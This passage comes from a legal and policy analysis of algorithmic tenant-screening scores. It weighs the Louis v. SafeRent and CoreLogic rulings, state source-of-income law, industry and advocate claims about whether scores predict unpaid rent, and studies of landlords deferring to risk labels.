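The firm and the landlord divide the work differently under the two products. The table compares the trial record on CrimSAFE with what the *Louis* plaintiffs alleged about the score. Those allegations never went to trial.

| Decision | CrimSAFE | SafeRent Score |
|---|---|---|
| What counts against an applicant | Landlord chooses from the firm's options | SafeRent chooses |
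| How much each item counts | Landlord sets limits on severity and age | SafeRent sets the weights and keeps them secret |
| Passing standard | Landlord | Landlord sets the minimum score |
| What the landlord can see | Full record, unless it restricts access | Score and recommendation |
| Final approval | Landlord | Landlord, though one told Louis it could not override the result |

A renter's best case starts with the first two rows. The Second Circuit excused CoreLogic because the landlord set the screening policy, but SafeRent itself chose to count card debt and ignore vouchers. A landlord that raises its minimum score from 560 to 600 will reject more people, but SafeRent's formula still determines how applicants rank. If the formula scores voucher holders too low, the error affects the landlord's decisions at every cutoff, and the landlord cannot correct it because it never sees the formula.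 Metropolitan's statement that it "cannot override the outcome" comes close to describing itself as a mere conduit.

SafeRent's strongest argument is that a score alone does not reject anyone. An applicant with a score of 580 can pass at one building and fail at another because the landlords made different choices. Landlords also choose whether to buy the score and whether to follow it. Corcoran, for example, accepted Douglas on appeal despite the screening result. On this view, the denial happens at least one step after SafeRent's conduct, just as it did with CrimSAFE. A low score may make housing harder to get, but the Second Circuit held that this is not enough.

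The renter has the stronger argument if landlords usually follow the recommendation. If SafeRent returned "decline" for 1,000 applicants and landlords rejected 990 of them, it would be hard to say the landlords were exercising independent judgment. If they instead accepted 300 after checking references, SafeRent could plausibly call the score one piece of advice among several. These numbers are invented, and the case settled before a trial could establish the real ones.

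The CoreLogic decision does not bind federal courts in Massachusetts, which are in the First Circuit. In a 1993 footnote that the Second Circuit cited, the First Circuit noted that the Act may cover people who neither sell nor rent property. The footnote helps renters argue that the Act covers screening companies, but it does not settle causation. *Bank of America* binds every federal court, so a Massachusetts plaintiff would also have to prove a direct relation. Kelley's observation that several parties can contribute to one harm would not by itself meet that requirement after a trial.

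In Connecticut, New York and Vermont, where the decision binds federal courts, renters now have more reason to sue the landlord, whose link to the denial is direct. Suing landlords is less efficient, because a win against one changes only that landlord's policy, while the SafeRent settlement changed a product that many landlords use. It could still put pressure on screening firms if landlords asked them for evidence that their scores are lawful.

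### State law

State law gives some voucher holders a more direct claim. In states that ban source-of-income discrimination, such as Massachusetts, having a voucher is itself a protected trait. A plaintiff there can challenge a score for its effect on voucher holders without proving a racial disparity, which was the weakest part of the statistics in *Louis*. The executive order and the repeal of HUD's rule do not change these state bans.

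States can also have their own disparate-impact rules. Kelley applied the Massachusetts housing law to SafeRent only through its aiding-and-abetting provision. Under that provision, a renter would normally have to show that the landlord broke the law before the firm could be liable for helping. An advocacy group that lacks standing in federal court may still be able to sue in state court, because the constitutional limit that defeated the Connecticut group applies only to federal courts.

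On September 17, 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They wrote that disparate-impact protections remain legal and enforceable, and that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. They also recommended collecting data to check whether policies are fair. SafeRent had called this legally risky when it would mean asking applicants about race. NFHA (2026) welcomed the guidance and said it covers housing and lending. The attorneys general stated that it creates no new rights or obligations, so it is useful to renters mainly as a sign that these states intend to bring cases. New York and Vermont signed it, but Connecticut, where Arroyo lived, did not.

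The executive order could eventually affect some of these state rules. In it, the White House instructs the U.S. Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules that concern federally protected traits, such as race or sex. That review would cover a state rule against racial disparities in tenant screening but not a ban on source-of-income discrimination, because federal law does not protect renters on that basis.

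## What fair-housing advocates and screening firms argue about scoring

The parties in *Louis* settled before any court could decide whether the SafeRent Score predicts unpaid rent, or whether a fairer score would work just as well. Advocates and screening firms have argued about both questions in briefs, comments to regulators and research.

The screening industry's main advocate is the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), a trade group for credit bureaus and tenant-screening firms, which filed a brief supporting SafeRent in *Louis*. In the CoreLogic appeal, CDIA and the Professional Background Screening Association (PBSA) warned of "wide-ranging impacts" beyond that case (CDIA and PBSA, 2024). The National Fair Housing Alliance and five other housing groups supported the renter in the same appeal. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a leading critic of screening reports, helped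 represent the *Louis* plaintiffs.

### Do credit and eviction records predict unpaid rent?

CDIA argues that people's records of paying debts and past landlords show whether they are able and willing to pay rent. Its 2023 brief for SafeRent cites a 2013 study by the credit bureau Experian, which found that applicants with a general credit score of 501 to 699 were seven times more likely to default on a lease than applicants with 700 or more.

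That is a large difference, but a landlord cannot tell from the ratio alone how many people in the lower band would pay. If 1% of the higher band defaulted, about 7% of the lower band would, and 93% would not. If 5% of the higher band defaulted, 35% of the lower band would. A landlord could defend a cutoff of 700 much more easily in the second case.

The same figure also supports the renters' argument. If its scale is comparable to that of the median scores in the *Louis* complaint, a cutoff of 700 would exclude most Black and Hispanic consumers but fewer than half of White consumers.

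CDIA's *Comment to Tenant Screening Request for Information* (2023), sent to two federal regulators, also cites a 2016 analysis by TransUnion. Like Experian, TransUnion is a credit bureau that sells the data it is vouching for. The analysis found that evicted residents had nearly three times as many earlier eviction and rental-collection records as other residents, but this does not show how many people with such records are later evicted. TransUnion also advertises that its ResidentScore predicts eviction 15% better than a traditional credit score, a figure that means little without the measure and sample behind it.

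According to CDIA, outside experts test lease-risk scores and clients can see summaries, but the audits stay confidential to protect intellectual property and because of "litigation concerns". NCLC (2025) wrote that landlords often follow scores "despite the absence of any evidence that they are actually predictive". This goes too far, since the bureaus' figures are some evidence, but renters cannot check them. Even careful internal tests are limited because firms see how accepted tenants pay but rarely learn how rejected applicants would have paid.

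CDIA has a better case on eviction records. A court filing concerns rent directly, and CDIA says landlords file only as a last resort because filing is expensive. But *Which Information Matters?* (2022), by the MIT researcher Wonyoung So, reviews studies showing that some landlords file repeatedly against the same tenant to collect late rent, without planning to remove the tenant. In Washington, D.C., only 5.5% of the evictions filed in 2018 ended with the tenant's removal.

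A tenant whose landlord sues over late rent has usually paid late, so that figure does not refute CDIA. But a filing alone does not distinguish a tenant who caught up within a month from one who left owing thousands. It can also mislead when the tenant did nothing wrong, which Monica Douglas said was the case in her own eviction.

### Does the prediction hold for voucher holders?

In an interview that NCLC (2026) republished, NCLC's Chi Chi Wu called credit checks on voucher holders "especially illogical" because the government pays most of their rent. She added that many people have poor credit because they lost a job or fell ill. A voucher holder's share of the rent depends on income, so a setback like the one that ruined their credit need not lead to missed rent now. The Equal Rights Center's *Credit Screenings* goes further, saying credit history is "not a relevant predictor" of a voucher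 holder's ability to pay.

The industry replies that plenty of risk remains. SafeRent pointed to the complaint's own figure that Massachusetts voucher holders spend an average of $423 a month on rent and utilities. It also noted that a hardship exemption does not help the landlord if the tenant fails to ask for it. CDIA adds that agencies can pay late and tenants can lose their eligibility. Even with a subsidy, tenants who run short of money for food or utilities may fall behind on their share.

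Eviction costs are probably the landlord's best argument. CDIA cites a national estimate of $3,500 per eviction, covering legal fees, damage and lost rent, and says the total can reach $10,000 in some places. The $3,500 estimate is more than the average voucher holder spends on rent and utilities in eight months.

These costs justify a credit check only if credit history predicts evictions or damage among voucher holders. CDIA's comment gives no default rate for voucher holders. In a 2020 press release, HUD said that credit models overstate the risk posed by families with extremely low incomes. HUD's statement supports the advocates, but it is about credit risk in general rather than leases specifically.

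Newer research measures who gets rejected rather than who pays. *Choice denied* (Gade and Hangen, 2025) compares landlords' published screening criteria with household finances from a national survey. *Researchers Assess Impact of Tenant Screening Practices on Housing Choice Voucher Holders* (Harati, 2025) reports that Gade and Hangen collected more than 1,200 screening documents and estimated each group's chance of rejection.

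| Renters | All criteria | Minimum credit score alone | Rent-to-income limit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current voucher holders | 10.3% | 6.3% | Under 1% |
| Eligible for a voucher, treated as new holders | 8.5% | 4.9% | Under 1% |
| Not eligible for a subsidy | 45.3% | 5.7% | 39% |

In the credit-score column, minimum scores would exclude 6.3% of voucher holders and 5.7% of renters who are not eligible for a subsidy. Such a small gap tends to weaken the *Louis* plaintiffs' source-of-income claim. The estimate is not conclusive, because the researchers modeled published cutoffs rather than the SafeRent Score, and their voucher group may include some public-housing residents.

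Voucher holders do well overall in this model largely because the researchers assumed that landlords compare income with the tenant's share of the rent. A landlord who used the full rent would reject many more of them. Some landlords also require tenants to have a fixed sum, commonly $800 a month, left after rent and debt payments. That rule would count against 28.4% of current voucher holders.

### Are scores fairer than a landlord's own judgment?

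CDIA contrasts scores with what it calls the "gut proxy", a landlord's personal impression of an applicant. It cites a 2021 study by Rosen, Garboden and Cossyleon, who surveyed 157 housing providers in four cities. Smaller landlords often judged applicants by appearance, family status or race, and some inspected applicants' current homes. Of the landlords with one to five units, 41% relied on gut feeling.

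CDIA also warns against withholding information about applicants from landlords, who may rely on stereotypes instead. It cites a 2022 working paper by Gorzig and Rho from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis as evidence that minority renters get fewer positive responses when landlords know less about applicants. A 2018 experiment by Agan and Starr found a similar effect in hiring. White applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before employers had to remove a criminal-record question from their application forms, and 43% more afterward.

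These findings are a serious objection to hiding records from landlords, but the *Louis* settlement removes only SafeRent's score for voucher holders and leaves landlords with the underlying report. The closer comparison is therefore between using a score and using the records behind it.

In the 2022 study, So tested something like this with simulated reports. The 209 participants, recruited online, said they were landlords, and each judged 25 applicants. One group saw only that a record existed, another saw its details, and a third saw a low, medium or high risk label and could click to see the details. The table converts So's published odds into approximate acceptance rates for applicants with eviction records and for those with no record at all.

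| Applicant's record | Record only | Details shown | Risk label shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Eviction case filed, dismissed or settled | 74% | 74% | 65% |
| Eviction ordered by a court | 73% | 68% | 42% |

Landlords who saw the details treated a dismissed case almost like a court-ordered eviction, and the six-point gap (74% versus 68%) was not statistically significant. With a label, the gap widened to 23 points. The study interprets this as automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's assessment even when better information is available.

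The results also give CDIA some support. The "high" label was correct in this experiment, because it appeared on eviction cases only when a court had ordered the eviction. Landlords who followed it distinguished those cases from other eviction cases, which landlords with the full details mostly failed to do. But they would probably follow a bad label, such as one that ignores a voucher, just as readily.

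The experiment gave every applicant "fair" credit and did not involve vouchers, so it cannot show how landlords would respond to a SafeRent Score. About 87% of the participants managed ten units or fewer, and large companies may work differently. A researcher interviewed by Local Housing Solutions said that big professional managers enter applicants' information into a computer and the on-site manager has little authority to overrule the result.

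Among the participants who explained their decisions, 49% said they applied a blanket rule to eviction records. A landlord who receives a full report instead of a score under the settlement may therefore not read it carefully.

The advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 400 landlords in California and 100 each in Georgia and North Carolina for *Screened Out of Housing Update* (2025). It found that 36.5% followed the screening recommendation without further review, though it cautioned that the samples were modest. Only 60% of the landlords received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation. If everyone who followed the recommendation without further review came from that group, they would make up about 61% of it.

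CDIA says landlords "regularly override" an initial recommendation, but it also says that screening firms often do not know what the landlord decided and that market-wide numbers are not generally available. TechEquity's survey is better evidence, even with its small samples. Still, the deference it found is well short of the near-total deference that would mean landlords simply pass on the firm's decision.

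The two sides also disagree about how common errors are. NCLC says that reports often attach records to the wrong person or include sealed cases. CDIA answers that only 0.35% of one member's reports lead to a consumer inquiry about accuracy. That figure may understate the errors, because it is hard for tenants to dispute a report from a company they cannot name, and only 3% of the roughly 2,200 tenants in TechEquity's surveys could name the company that had screened them.

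The industry also argues that scores make decisions consistent. CDIA says landlords worry that weighing each applicant's circumstances will expose them to claims of unequal treatment. In *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap* (2026), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asks landlords to invite explanations when people apply, because most applicants lack the time or resources to appeal. These positions are compatible if the landlord gives every applicant the same chance to explain. That chance would have helped Louis, whose landlord references reached Metropolitan only after it had rejected her.

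### Could a less discriminatory score predict as well?

At the last step of the disparate-impact test, a renter must show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, and the industry's own marketing suggests that one may. CDIA says that scores built for leasing often predict tenants' performance better than general credit scores do, and that rent-payment history helps people with thin credit files get approved.

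CDIA also prefers eviction records to credit accounts because they concern the outcome a landlord wants to predict, whereas credit accounts are only a "proxy for rental history". A plaintiff could quote this to support dropping non-tenancy debt, but most purpose-built scores seem to use credit data as well, so their accuracy does not show how a score would perform without card or medical debt. Neither CDIA's comment nor the Leadership Conference's recommendations measure how much accuracy would be lost.

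Dropping debt from the score could also shift the disparity instead of shrinking it. A score without credit history would have to rely more on eviction records, and So cites research showing that evictions disproportionately affect Black women. An expert would have to test the whole score on real applicants to find out.

The Leadership Conference asks landlords to prefer bank-transaction data to minimum credit scores, and not to deny housing because of eviction history. Bank data could show whether a voucher holder has reliably paid a small share of the rent, which a general credit score cannot. The recommendations include no figures on how well such data predicts lease performance.

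CDIA objects to hiding eviction records because doing so creates no new housing. It argues that when a court seals an applicant's record, that applicant can displace someone with no eviction history and minor credit problems. This is a real harm where apartments are scarce. But the displaced person in CDIA's example closely resembles Mary Louis, who had a long record of paying rent and a low score. The example therefore supports ignoring old card debt as much as it supports keeping eviction records.

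**A separate model for voucher holders** would address the plaintiffs' complaint most directly. It would predict whether tenants pay their own share, damage the apartment or face eviction, instead of treating them as liable for the full rent. The firm would need data on outcomes for many past voucher tenants and would need to know which applicants have vouchers. CDIA says landlords are often afraid to ask because the question might look like discrimination. The settlement makes this less of an obstacle for SafeRent, whose customers must now certify that an applicant has no voucher before they can see a score.

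Outside validation of scores has a precedent in mortgage lending. In October 2022 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, validated two new credit scores after a multi-year process. This shows that a public body can examine a proprietary score without publishing the formula, though a score approved for mortgages may not work for renters.

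Race data is harder to get for rental applicants than for mortgage applicants. CDIA says federal law provides for collecting it in the mortgage process but not in renting, and most landlords are reluctant to ask. An outside validator could match past applicants to race data held elsewhere, so that neither the landlord nor the screening firm sees it. Without a step like this, a validator could test a score's accuracy but not its racial disparity. The settlement's validation clause requires only that the score be valid for voucher holders, so a validator could apply the clause without checking race.

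### Does liability push firms to balance outcomes by race?

When HUD proposed deleting its disparate-impact rule, it argued that the rule can trigger liability for "any variance in outcomes" among protected groups. If that were true, a firm's safest course would be to adjust its score until every group passed at the same rate. SafeRent made a related argument in 2022, that the *Louis* claims would force race into every housing decision.

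The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2026), a civil-rights law organization, replied in its comment on the proposal that this misstates the three-step test, in which a disparity is only the start of the renter's case.

The Legal Defense Fund is right about what the disparate-impact test requires. A landlord can keep a cutoff that rejects one group twice as often as another if the cutoff reduces unpaid rent and the renter cannot find an alternative that works as well. The landlord could not defend the cutoff by setting a lower minimum score for Black applicants, because the Fair Housing Act directly bans treating people differently by race.

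A lawsuit is expensive even for a defendant who would win, so a cautious firm may try to avoid any disparity large enough to prompt one. The Legal Defense Fund itself says that housing providers must keep checking whether their practices cause disproportionate harm and look for less discriminatory alternatives. A firm cannot do this for race without looking at results by race. If it finds two equally accurate scores and picks the one with the smaller gap, race has influenced its choice, even though the same formula then applies to every applicant. This is much milder than a quota, but people who object to any use of race will still object.

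CDIA, speaking for the industry, says landlords respond to the risk of discrimination claims by adopting standardized criteria and refusing to depart from them, which may explain why Metropolitan would not consider Louis's references. CDIA's account does not describe racial balancing.

The Legal Defense Fund cites *Louis* as an example of disparate-impact law at work, but it overstates the case. Its comment presents higher rejection rates for voucher holders as a fact, when Kelley had only found the allegations plausible. SafeRent then stopped scoring voucher holders, although no one had tested whether the score was justified. Liability can therefore remove a criterion that might have survived a trial, though advocates tend to suggest that it removes only criteria a court has found unjustified. Still, SafeRent did not adopt a racial target, since the settlement protects voucher holders regardless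 of race.
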